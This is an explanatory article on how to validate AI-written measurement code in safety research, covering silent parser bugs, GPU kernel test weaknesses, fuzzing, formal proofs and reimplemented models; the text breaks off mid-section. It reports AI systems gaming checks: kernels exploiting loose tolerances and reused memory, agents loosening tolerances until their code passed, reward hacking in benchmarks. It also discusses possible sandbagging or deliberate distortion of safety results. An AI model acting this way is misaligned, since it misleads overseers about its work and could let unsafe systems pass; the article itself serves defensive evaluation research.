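# Validating AI-written measurement code in AI safety research

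## Why wrong measurement code is hard to notice

AI safety research studies how AI systems behave, how that behaviour could cause harm and how to prevent that harm. Much of the field is experimental. A researcher gives a language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models) hundreds or thousands of prompts, records the responses, and publishes a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model carried out. Other researchers measure the quantities a model computes while producing an answer and publish numbers about those. Developers rely on these numbers when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

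Software computes nearly all numerical results in AI safety research. Measurement code is the software whose output is the research result itself, such as a score, an accuracy, or a difference between two averages. When it crashes or gives an error message, someone fixes it. A silent bug is an error that lets the code run to the end and return a plausible but false number. Scientists struggled with silent bugs long before language models existed, but language models now write much of the code, so the person who publishes the number may never have thought through the program that produced it.

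### From a model's output to a published number

In a test of whether a model helps with dangerous requests, a program called the harness sends each request to the model and stores the reply. Often a second language model, the judge, reads the reply and writes a verdict. A short piece of code called a parser extracts the verdict from the judge's text, and a scorer turns it into a 1 or a 0. Statistical code then calculates the fraction of requests that scored 1 and puts an error bar around it.

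Research on a model's internals starts from its activations, the arrays of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers save the activations from one layer at one position in each text and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations alone whether a text has some property, such as being false. They then publish the probe's accuracy on texts not used in training, or a plot of how the activations differ between two conditions.

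Every step on either route can fail without a crash.

| Step | What the code does | A silent bug at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Sends prompts and stores replies | Cuts long replies off before the harmful part |
| Parser | Extracts the verdict or answer | Returns "harmless" when it finds no verdict |
| Scorer | Compares answers with an answer key | Reads the key one row out of step |
| Statistics | Averages and computes error bars | Drops failed runs from the total |
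| Activation recording | Saves one layer's numbers | Saves the neighbouring layer's instead |
| Probe | Learns on some texts, predicts on others | Lets training texts into the test set |
| Plot | Draws the averages | Swaps the labels of two conditions |

Wrong measurement code produces numbers that look like findings. If a scorer for a four-option multiple-choice test reads the answer key off by one row, it scores a model at about 25%, the same as guessing. A probe with training texts in its test set looks unusually accurate, which its author may take for a good result. Measurement code also relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one numerical operation on a graphics processor (GPU). Rounding makes even correct kernels give slightly different answers, so a test has to tolerate some difference and can miss a small error.

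Well-funded laboratories make these mistakes too. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the reasoning its models write before they answer had leaked into the calculation of rewards during training. Anthropic estimated that the leak affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A separate bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it should only have learned to flag. These were faults in training rather than in a published measurement, but code that computes a reward does the same job as a scorer. Benzinga does not report whether people or models wrote the faulty code.

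Faults in evaluations have also gone unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models were unintentionally given open internet access 141,006 times. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer uses to justify releasing a system. The audit is evidence about measurement in general, whoever wrote the tasks, but it shows that a popular test can keep producing scores while a good part of it is faulty.

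### How much of the code models write

The available figures are for related kinds of code, so they are only indirect evidence about measurement code. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, the shared code that it runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an earlier figure of more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. By then, engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, which leaves less time to read each line.

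The Anthropic figure covers only merged code, so it probably misses a good deal of measurement code. A researcher may write an experiment script in an afternoon, run it twice and never merge it. Models probably don't write a much smaller share of such scripts, since they are short and get less review. A broader measure suggests a lower level of independence. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

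OpenAI has published success rates, which bear more directly on reliability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November estimates. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Working without human help, they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

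Success varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its replies. The low figure is a concern for measurement because a harness gets a model's replies through this kind of software. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may reflect better delegation as well as better models.

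None of these rates measures the share of tasks that looked successful but were not. That share matters most because a failure that passes for a success ends up in a paper, while one the researcher sees only takes some time. The method behind OpenAI's earlier figures shows how hard the two are to separate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, where a silent bug would be most likely. Even among the successes, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

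### The oracle problem

In ordinary software testing, the tester runs the program on some input and compares the output with a known correct answer. Testers call the source of that answer a test oracle. It can be a list of expected results or, as *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* explains, a reference program that generates them. A payroll program has an oracle, because an accountant can work out a few salaries by hand.

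Research code usually has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct. If the researcher already knew how many responses were harmful, there would be no reason to run the evaluation. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if using one would take an impractical amount of effort. These include programs written to find an unknown answer, programs with more output than anyone can check, and programs whose testers have the wrong idea of what the output should be. A large safety evaluation can have all of these problems, because the true rate of harm is unknown, nobody will read 50,000 replies, and the research team may disagree about what "harmful" means.

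Some outputs are recognizably wrong even without an oracle to supply the right value. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A harm rate of 130% would be wrong in the same way. But silent bugs tend to produce plausible rates, such as 3% or 25%, which pass a range check.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues, classes crashes as implicit oracles because a crash reveals a fault in almost any program, and a tester can recognize it without knowing what the program is for. But because checking for crashes doesn't take the program's purpose into account, it can't show whether the program achieves that purpose.

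Errors are easier to find in a mathematical proof than in a measurement, because a proof lays out the steps on which its conclusion depends. A reader can find the bad step, and software can check a formal version. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. A reported harm rate of 3% doesn't include the steps that produced it, so anyone who doubts it has to go back to the code and the data.

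### Checks that do not need the answer

Software engineers have found several ways round the missing oracle, and four of them matter for measurement code.

Differential testing means running two implementations on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. William McKeeman named the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which applied it to C compilers. If several compilers receive the same source code and the resulting programs behave differently, some compiler is probably at fault. The second program is often a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program that computes the same quantity, but the method works even if neither program is known to be right. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the comparison a "pseudo-oracle", since disagreement proves that at least one program has a bug while agreement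 only makes correctness more likely.

How much more likely a program is to be correct when others agree with it depends on the programs and the inputs. He and colleagues have a language model write many candidate programs for one task, run them all on the same inputs, sort them into two groups by behaviour and pick the most central member of the larger group. This works only if wrong programs tend to make different mistakes rather than share the same one (correlated errors). Random inputs mostly exercise a program's common paths and miss bugs in rarely used branches, so He and colleagues use a tool that records which parts of the code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new parts.

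A known-answer test runs the code on an input whose correct output is known independently of that code. The researcher may label some examples by hand or construct an input for which theory determines the result. For example, if the researcher shuffles a probe's labels at random, the probe has nothing to learn, and its accuracy on fresh texts should fall to about 50% when the two classes are equally common. If it stays at 80%, information is leaking from somewhere. Passing a known-answer test only shows that the code works on inputs similar to the ones tested.

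A metamorphic test checks that a known change to the input produces a known change in the output, so the researcher does not need to know the right answer for any single input. For example, shuffling the responses must not change the harm rate, and duplicating every response must double the count of harmful ones without changing the rate. A wrong program can still pass both tests, as one that always returns zero would.

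Researchers can plant errors in code to see whether a test suite or a reviewer catches them. Doing this systematically is called mutation testing. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is roughly 60%. That rate is a much weaker guide to how often they would catch errors that nobody thought to plant.

### A parser that turns 8% into 3%

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to risky requests and 80 of them are harmful, so the true rate is 8%. A judge model reads all the responses and gets every verdict right. It is told to finish with the line "VERDICT: HARMFUL" or "VERDICT: HARMLESS", and it nearly always does. But for 50 of the harmful responses, it writes something like "Verdict: harmful, because the reply names a supplier". The parser searches for the exact line and, because it has to return something, returns "harmless" when the line is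 missing.

The scorer counts 30 harmful responses out of 1,000, so the researcher reports a rate of 3%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of about 1.9% to 4.1%. The true rate is far outside this range, because the formula accounts for random variation in the model's responses but assumes that the code counted each one correctly.

The program finishes without an error message because the line that makes the result wrong also prevents a crash. Asking the model that wrote the code for a summary does not help much either. "The script extracts the judge's verdict and computes the share of harmful responses" describes the faulty program as well as it describes a correct one. A more detailed summary might mention that missing verdicts default to "harmless", and a careful reader might question that. But the default sounds like a sensible precaution,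 and the reader would have to look at the data to find that 50 verdicts came in a format the parser cannot read.

A known-answer test can catch the bug if its examples come from real output. Suppose the researcher draws 100 of the judge's 1,000 texts at random, reads the verdicts and compares them with the parser's results. On average, the sample will contain five of the 50 misread verdicts, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. With a sample of only 20, that chance is about 35%. Ten examples that the researcher or a model makes up in the prescribed format won't reveal the bug, because the parser handles that format correctly.

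Differential testing also catches this error. A second parser, which looks for the last occurrence of "harmful" or "harmless" in upper or lower case, gives a different label from the first on 50 texts, always in the same direction. Reading two or three of them shows why. If the second parser also required the exact line and defaulted to "harmless", both would return the same wrong labels.

The neatest test here is the metamorphic one, in which the researcher swaps the words "harmful" and "harmless" in all of the judge's verdicts and runs the parser again. Each verdict should count as harmful in exactly one of the two runs, so the two harmful counts should add up to 1,000. The first count is 30 and the second is 920, because the parser records the 50 verdicts it cannot read as "harmless" in both runs. The sum is 950, and the shortfall of 50 is the number of unreadable verdicts. The researcher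 can find this number without knowing the true rate or labelling any responses.

Deliberately planting an error in the code shows what the tests miss, though it doesn't reveal the original bug. If someone changes the parser's default from "harmless" to "harmful" and reruns the ten tidy examples, they all still pass, because no test reaches that line. The easiest fix is to have the parser return "no verdict found" as a third result and print how often that happens. People who see 30 harmful, 920 harmless and 50 with no verdict will check the 50.

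People are less likely to check a result they expected or hoped for, and a low rate of harm is good news for the developer. If the bug had raised the rate to 40% instead of lowering it to 3%, the team would probably have spent the next day looking for it. The error is worse when it affects only one side of a comparison. Suppose the developer retrains the model, its replies grow longer, and the judge therefore starts adding explanations to the verdict line. The parser read every verdict before the retraining but now misses 50. The measured rate drops from 8% to 3%, and a training method that did nothing for safety appears to have removed more than half of the harm.

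### Mistakes, shortcuts and distortion

The faulty default in the parser could have several causes. The model that wrote the code may have made an honest mistake by not allowing for a judge that strays from the format. It may have taken a shortcut to appear successful, adding a default value because the script kept crashing on unreadable verdicts and the task was to produce a script that runs. Or it may have lowered the rate deliberately to serve some end of its own, such as getting a model like itself released. The line of code is the same in each case, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell the causes apart, such as the record of the model's actions and reasoning as it wrote the code, or its behaviour when the incentives change.

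The distinction matters because checks catch honest mistakes more reliably than shortcuts or deliberate distortion. An honest mistake isn't shaped by the tests, so any test that runs the faulty line has a fair chance of exposing it. A model taking shortcuts writes code to satisfy the checks it can see, so if success means passing ten tests, the code will pass them even if its measurements are wrong. A model that deliberately distorts results may evade even a hidden test if it can guess what the test looks like, and a second model of the same kind may be a poor reviewer.

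The evidence for the three is uneven. Nobody disputes that models make honest mistakes. Shortcuts are also well documented. Benzinga notes that Anthropic has observed models taking misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the successful runs on its longest software tasks and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Deliberate distortion is so far mainly a possibility that developers plan for. Thezvi reports that the dangers listed in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report include targeted undermining of safety research and broad "sandbagging" on it, which means doing the work worse than the model could.

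The same report does not count honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, as misalignment. Its definition, which thezvi quotes, covers computations that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic has set for the model. Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings therefore does not cover a model that mistakenly writes "harmless" as the default in a safety evaluation. The evaluation could then clear a dangerous system as easily as if the model were misaligned.

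## GPU kernels that pass the usual test and are wrong

Kernels should be the easiest measurement code to check. A kernel that multiplies two matrices has a precisely defined job, and a tester can compare its output with that of a trusted program that does the same job. Most research code has no such reference. Safety researchers rely on kernels every time they run a model, because a long chain of kernel calls produces each reply and each recorded activation.

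Engineers rewrite the same GPU kernels for each GPU generation, number format and programming language, as Vu and Tan point out in *Racer* (2026). They increasingly have language models do this. The median kernel that agents wrote for *CompoundingKernel* (2026) is about 7,000 lines long, and the agents produce kernels faster than anyone could read and check them. In practice, a kernel counts as correct if it passes an automated test.

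### How KernelBench judges a kernel

The best-known version of that test comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Stanford researchers published in 2025. In each task, a model gets a short program in PyTorch, the software library most AI researchers use, and has to write a faster kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. In the KernelBench paper, models struggled to write correct kernels. By early 2026 several systems passed most of the tasks at the easiest level, according to Martínez and Sorensen's *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (2026), and people had moved on to asking how fast the kernels were.

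KernelBench checks whether a kernel is correct by running it and PyTorch on the same random inputs of a fixed shape (the dimensions of the arrays) and comparing the outputs. This is differential testing with PyTorch as the reference implementation. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), each task uses five inputs, all with the same shape and number format. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that differential testing is also common in other benchmarks and in the agents that write kernels.

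The comparison has to allow for rounding, so it uses a tolerance. Two numbers a and b count as equal if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. Every pair of matching numbers in the two outputs has to satisfy the rule. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026).

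At the 32-bit setting, the test allows a difference of about 0.1 when the correct value is 1,000, which is strict. But it allows a difference of 0.0001 when the correct value is 0.0000025, forty times the value itself, so a kernel can return zero and pass.

### Why correct kernels disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The common 16-bit format, half precision, keeps 11 binary digits, or about three decimal digits. After every addition the GPU rounds the result to a number the format can hold, so the order of the additions can change the result. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring half-precision numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 comes to 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) comes to 2,050.

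GPUs compute long sums quickly by splitting them among many threads and adding the subtotals. A fast kernel and PyTorch therefore rarely add numbers in the same order, and there is no general reason to trust one order over the other.

Martínez and Sorensen, who audited KernelBench's test at Microsoft Research, found that it rejects some correct kernels for this reason. They submitted a textbook matrix-multiplication kernel for a task that multiplies a matrix by a vector, and it failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. The kernel computed each output by adding about a million products from left to right. When they switched to Kahan summation, which carries the rounding error of each addition into the next, the maximum difference fell to about 0.03.

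An error of 53.5 could come from rounding if the outputs are large. Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as of order one, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of their description. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as they do in KernelBench's softmax task, a million products add up to about 262,000. An error of 53.5 is then 0.02%, which is still about twice what the tolerance allows.

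They also reran five matrix kernels that models had written in Triton, another language for GPU programming. All five failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. By default, Triton speeds up multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs by shortening 32-bit numbers first. With full 32-bit multiplication, the five kernels passed the original test.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, sets the tolerance at 0.001 to allow for the errors of about 0.0006 expected from rounding in long parallel sums. But testing a single kernel cannot show how much error a whole model can tolerate. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a generated kernel that passed all its unit tests and still lowered a model's score on a mathematics test.

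Loosening the tolerance lets real errors through. For example, leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. A kernel that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead would return −0.01 for an input of −0.1, when the correct answer is −0.001. The result is ten times the correct value, but the difference of 0.009 is within the 16-bit tolerance. An input of −1 would expose the error, but positive inputs would not at any tolerance, because the kernel handles them correctly.

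### Two bugs that ordinary inputs miss

Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 ones, one after another, and keeps the running total in half precision. The total rises correctly to 2,048. The next addition gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and every addition after that has the same result. The kernel therefore returns 2,048, and dividing by 4,096 gives an average of 0.5 instead of 1.

A rate can go wrong in the same way. If 8,000 of 100,000 replies are harmful and the code counts them in half precision (16 bits), the count sticks at 2,048 and the rate comes out at about 2% instead of 8%. Few people would choose to count replies this way, but researchers often store activations in 16-bit arrays, and a hand-written sum that keeps its input's format has the same bug.

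The tolerance is tight enough to catch this bug. On 4,096 ones, the 16-bit rule allows a difference of about 41, and the kernel is off by 2,048. The test misses the bug only if it never uses such an input. The kernel is exactly right on 1,024 ones, so a benchmark that fixes the length at 1,024 would always pass it. A kernel in which 64 threads each add 64 ones and then combine their subtotals gets the correct sum of 4,096, even in half precision throughout.

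The second bug concerns softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Language models use it to choose each next word and in many of their internal steps. Its formula is

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the softmax outputs are about 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Adding the same constant to every input doesn't change the outputs, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A careful programmer therefore subtracts the largest input first and works with −2, −1 and 0.

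A kernel that skips the subtraction gives the same answers for small inputs. But the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and exp(x) exceeds that once x passes about 88.7. For inputs of 87, 88 and 89, the outputs should again be 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, but exp(89) becomes infinity, and so does the sum. The kernel outputs 0 for the first two and NaN ("not a number") for the third, because it divides infinity by infinity.

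A NaN is recognizable if someone looks. If nobody does, later code may check whether the score is above 0.5. That comparison is false for a NaN, so the reply counts as harmless. Inputs of 88, 88 and 88 cause a worse error because no NaN appears. Each exponential is about 1.65 × 10³⁸, which is small enough to represent, but their sum overflows to infinity. The kernel then returns three zeros, when each output should be a third.

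### Ten planted errors

Sarkar set out to show that fixed-shape tests pass kernels with simple mistakes. The collection has 26 kernels. Sixteen are correct, and Sarkar planted an error in each of the other 10, modelled on slips that language models make when they turn a formula into code. A kernel for GELU, a function used in many language models, omits a factor of 0.5. Others omit a square root or overwrite a running total instead of adding to it. The leaky-ReLU kernel uses 0.1 instead of 0.01.

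Sarkar then fuzzed the kernels, which means running them on many varied, automatically generated inputs. Each kernel comes with a description of which dimensions must match, and the fuzzer picks sizes that fit, mixing awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025 with regular ones such as 256. It runs 30 cases in 32-bit and 30 in 16-bit numbers. The reference program computes each answer in 64-bit numbers and then rounds it to the format under test, so its own rounding error hardly matters. Each operation has its own absolute tolerance in each format.

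The fuzzing caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones, with the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

One of the faulty softmax kernels shows why input shape matters. Kernels often read data in blocks whose size is a power of two and fill any unused places. For softmax, the filler should be minus infinity, because its exponential is 0. This kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1. Given three zeros and one filler, it divides by 4 instead of 3 and returns 0.25 for each input instead of 1/3. With 256 inputs, the answer is right because there are no unused places. The kernel failed 13 of 30 fuzzed cases. It failed none of 10 cases with regular sizes and 6 of 10 cases where all the sizes were awkward.

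Sarkar also reports that the faulty kernels had passed the usual fixed-shape test, but that claim looks weaker after a retest. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the same 26 kernels through eleven testing strategies, and every strategy caught all ten errors, including a plain comparison on five random inputs with a tolerance of 0.01.

Li and colleagues had to adapt each strategy to Sarkar's software, and the adapted versions may have used awkward sizes that a benchmark would not. That could explain how the plain comparison caught the softmax error, but it cannot explain the GELU result. Without the factor of 0.5, every GELU output doubles, so an input of 1 gives about 1.68 instead of 0.84, and the rule allows a difference of only about 0.02. Sarkar blames such misses on absolute tolerances that were larger than the error. Fixing a benchmark with tolerances that loose doesn't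 require fuzzing.

Neither result measures how often models make these mistakes. Sarkar states that the errors are planted and that the study does not estimate any model's bug rate.

### Softmax kernels that return zeros

In a Microsoft Research audit of KernelBench's own test, Martínez and Sorensen reviewed generated kernels and reran suspicious ones on other inputs. In some cases they deliberately broke a working kernel and checked whether it still passed.

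Softmax was the most troublesome task. KernelBench uses a matrix with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. The probabilities in each row sum to 1, so most are around 0.0000025, far below the tolerance of 0.0001. The test passed a kernel that skipped half the outputs and another that stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, their errors reached 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the tolerance. The test also passed a kernel with a race condition, in which some threads may read memory before others have finished writing to it.

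A kernel that fills the output with zeros passes too, and Martínez and Sorensen prove that it always will. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and e, so each row's sum is at least 393,216 and no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. This holds for every input in that range, so testing on more random draws of the same kind would not catch the error.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports two generated kernels that exploited small outputs in this way. KernelBench's cheat detection searches for calls to ready-made library functions, but these kernels made no such calls because they didn't do the computation at all.

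A metamorphic test that checks whether each row of a softmax adds up to 1 would have caught the zeros. The shifted kernel would still pass it, because moving the values along by one place barely changes a row's sum.

Martínez and Sorensen call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for kernels. Their examples show how badly a test can fail to catch errors when its tolerance is poorly matched to its inputs. But they chose softmax because it was a particularly bad case, and they have left the full audit for a later paper, so the examples are weak evidence of how many accepted kernels are wrong.

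### Kernels that models wrote

Li and colleagues collected 838 CUDA kernels that had already passed some earlier test from three public collections of generated code. They first compared each kernel with PyTorch on five random inputs, using KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance. This test accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and left 113 undecided. Wider testing found 32-bit failures in 136 of the 548 accepted kernels, or about 25%.

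The type of input mattered far more than the number of inputs.

| 32-bit inputs | Failures among all 838 | Failures among the 548 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws | 177 | 0 |
| 32 random draws of the same kind | 179 | 3 |
| 8 kinds of values, 4 draws each | 289 | 113 |
| 8 kinds of boundary values, 4 draws each | 309 | 132 |

The boundary values include zeros and very large or very small numbers. Running 32 ordinary inputs instead of 5 exposed errors in three of the accepted kernels, while the same number of runs on boundary values exposed errors in 132. *KernelBench-Verified* found something similar with hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures, mainly because some kernels returned their input unchanged, which can be the right answer when every number is positive.

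Li and colleagues stress that the 25% is not a bug rate, because the collections are not a random sample and some failures are debatable. One kernel differs from PyTorch on extremely small numbers because it adds a tiny constant before dividing by a square root, and many programmers would call that an improvement. Another 362 of the accepted kernels failed only in 16-bit formats. Nearly all of those could not run on 16-bit inputs at all, which a user would notice immediately.

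Li and colleagues also planted errors in previously accepted kernels. The five-input test missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 errors that demonstrably changed a kernel's behaviour. They could not determine whether another 450 errors changed behaviour, so the true miss rate may be higher.

Shah and Shrestha (2026) report more failures in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Their verifier checks twelve properties that a correct kernel should have, such as returning NaN or infinity when that is the correct result, giving the same result on every run, and working when the input shape changes. Of 2,638 generated kernels that a public system had accepted, 62.1% violated at least one property, and 39.5% had faults that would count as errors at any tolerance. How much these failures matter depends on the use. A kernel that fails only when the shape changes does no harm to someone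 who always uses the same shape, but a researcher who runs a model on texts of varying length will use many shapes.

One of these properties, determinism, is easy to check by running a kernel twice on the same input and comparing the outputs bit by bit. Wafer, a company that evaluates generated kernels, uses this check to catch a kernel that reads past the end of its memory, where the contents change from run to run. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a stricter version that also compares all of the memory after each run. Some correct kernels fail these checks because their threads may add subtotals in a different order each time.

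Wider testing takes little compute. Li and colleagues' full set of tests took about 65 GPU-hours for all 838 kernels, or less than five minutes per kernel. They also used OpenAI's Codex to help write some of their own measurement code, the scripts that totalled the results, and they checked its output against separate implementations.

### Sakana's speedups and the reused memory

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models rewrite PyTorch operations as CUDA kernels and keep the fastest versions. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. Programmers outside the company soon reran some of the kernels and found that the speedups were not real. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized, closed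 many of the loopholes and began revising its paper.

The exploit works because GPU software reuses memory. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch reference first, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. When the program no longer needs that block, PyTorch marks it as free without erasing it. The new kernel then requests a block of the same size and often receives the same one. If the kernel returns that block without writing to it, the evaluation code compares the reference's answer with itself and finds a perfect match. The kernel also looks extremely fast because it has done no work, so a system that selects for speed will favour such kernels whether or not any model intended to cheat.

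*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence, includes kernels of this kind in its list of ways models got round the test. Another way was to write a CUDA kernel and never call it. Li and colleagues found one such program, which passed 24 tests while running only ordinary PyTorch code. When they ran the unused kernel, its output had the wrong shape.

The problem is common enough that benchmark designers now plan for it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Some kernels replace the functions that measure time or compare outputs.

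In any differential test, the candidate and the reference must share no state. It is safest to run them in separate processes, each with its own copy of the inputs, save both outputs, and compare them with a third program. If they have to share a process, the candidate should run first, so that the right answer is not yet in memory.

A test needs to copy the inputs as well as the outputs. Li and colleagues found a ReLU kernel that overwrites its input, setting the negative numbers to zero. If the reference ran afterwards on the same array, there would be no negative numbers left, so it would return the same output and the test would pass even though the original data was gone. Shared data causes the same problem outside kernels. If a researcher compares a new scorer with an old one and both read verdicts from the same cache, the comparison doesn't test the code that produced those verdicts.

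### What a proof covers

A test checks a kernel only on the inputs that someone tried. Martínez and Sorensen point out that it is trivial to write a softmax kernel that behaves normally until a particular hidden value appears in the input. Random tests have almost no chance of hitting that value. A formal proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including any such hidden values among them.

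*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, a program built mostly at Stanford and Microsoft Research that tries to prove two kernels equivalent. Volta runs each kernel on symbols (x₀, x₁ and so on) instead of numbers, so the output is a formula. It also records which threads read and write each piece of memory, and reports any race condition or deadlock (a state in which all the threads wait for each other). If there are none, every possible order of the threads leads to the same formula. Volta then uses algebra to decide whether the two formulas are equal. It took less than three minutes on each kernel in the evaluation.

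Volta rejects kernels whose branches depend on the data. It also requires the number of threads and the array sizes in advance, so each proof holds for one fixed size. The softmax kernel with the wrong filler would need a separate proof at a size where the filler is used.

ProofWright, a 2025 system, uses language models to annotate existing CUDA code so that proof software can check it. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it proved that 74% of KernelBench's easiest kernels use memory safely and have no data races. But it proved that the kernel computes the right function for only 14%, all simple operations that process each number separately.

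Martínez and Sorensen had Claude write kernels in Kuiper, a language that requires a proof along with the code. They obtained proofs for all 100 of the easiest tasks. For 14 of them, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it guarantees only that the kernel would be right without rounding, and it sets no limit on the rounding error. The textbook kernel with the error of 53.5 satisfies the same specification as the version with Kahan summation.

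| Method | What a pass establishes | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's test | Agreement within a tolerance on a few inputs | Other shapes and values; shared state |
| Fuzzing with a 64-bit reference | Agreement within a tolerance on many varied inputs | Inputs nobody generated; a correct reference |
| Volta | Equal formulas over the real numbers, no races or deadlocks | Fixed sizes; rounding and overflow |
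| ProofWright | Safe memory use and no races; the right function in simple cases | Conditions on the input that the system infers |
| Kuiper | The specified function, exactly or apart from rounding | A correct specification, verifier and compiler |

A proof also shows only that a kernel meets its specification, which someone has to write. Early in the project, Martínez and Sorensen's agents submitted solutions that merely called PyTorch. The agents also wrote their own test programs and adjusted the tolerances until the kernels passed. The researchers had to ban both explicitly, and a person still reviewed every kernel. A specification is much less work to review than 7,000 lines of CUDA, because it is short and many kernels can share it.

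Rounding and overflow are a bigger gap for measurement, because a proof over the real numbers would miss both bugs described earlier. In real arithmetic, 4,096 ones add up to 4,096 in any order. The main example in Driscoll and colleagues is a proof that softmax without subtracting the maximum is equivalent to a version that tracks the maximum, but only the second can handle an input of 89 without overflowing. Comparing both kernels with a 64-bit reference on inputs of 87, 88 and 89 would expose the difference in a single run.

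## Checking a reimplemented model against the original

The same model can run in several programs. An open model consists of weights, the numbers set during training, and code that computes with them. The code usually comes from the Hugging Face Transformers library. Researchers who need tens of thousands of replies often load the weights into an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which does the same computation faster with different code. Those who study activations, the model's internal values, have often used TransformerLens, a library that for years reimplemented each model so that researchers could read and change those values.

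If the rebuilt program computes something slightly different from the original, the published result describes a model that nobody meant to study. Every kernel may pass its own test even though the program connects the kernels wrongly. Differential testing should work well because the original program is a reference implementation, but even two correct programs can give completely different answers to the same prompt.

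### How one rounding step changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score called a logit for every possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

A reimplemented model often doesn't reproduce the original's logits exactly. If the two programs add numbers in a different order in the first layer, the second layer gets slightly different inputs and adds rounding differences of its own, and so on up to the logits. This usually has no visible effect because the highest logit stays the highest, but it can change which token ranks first when two nearly tie.

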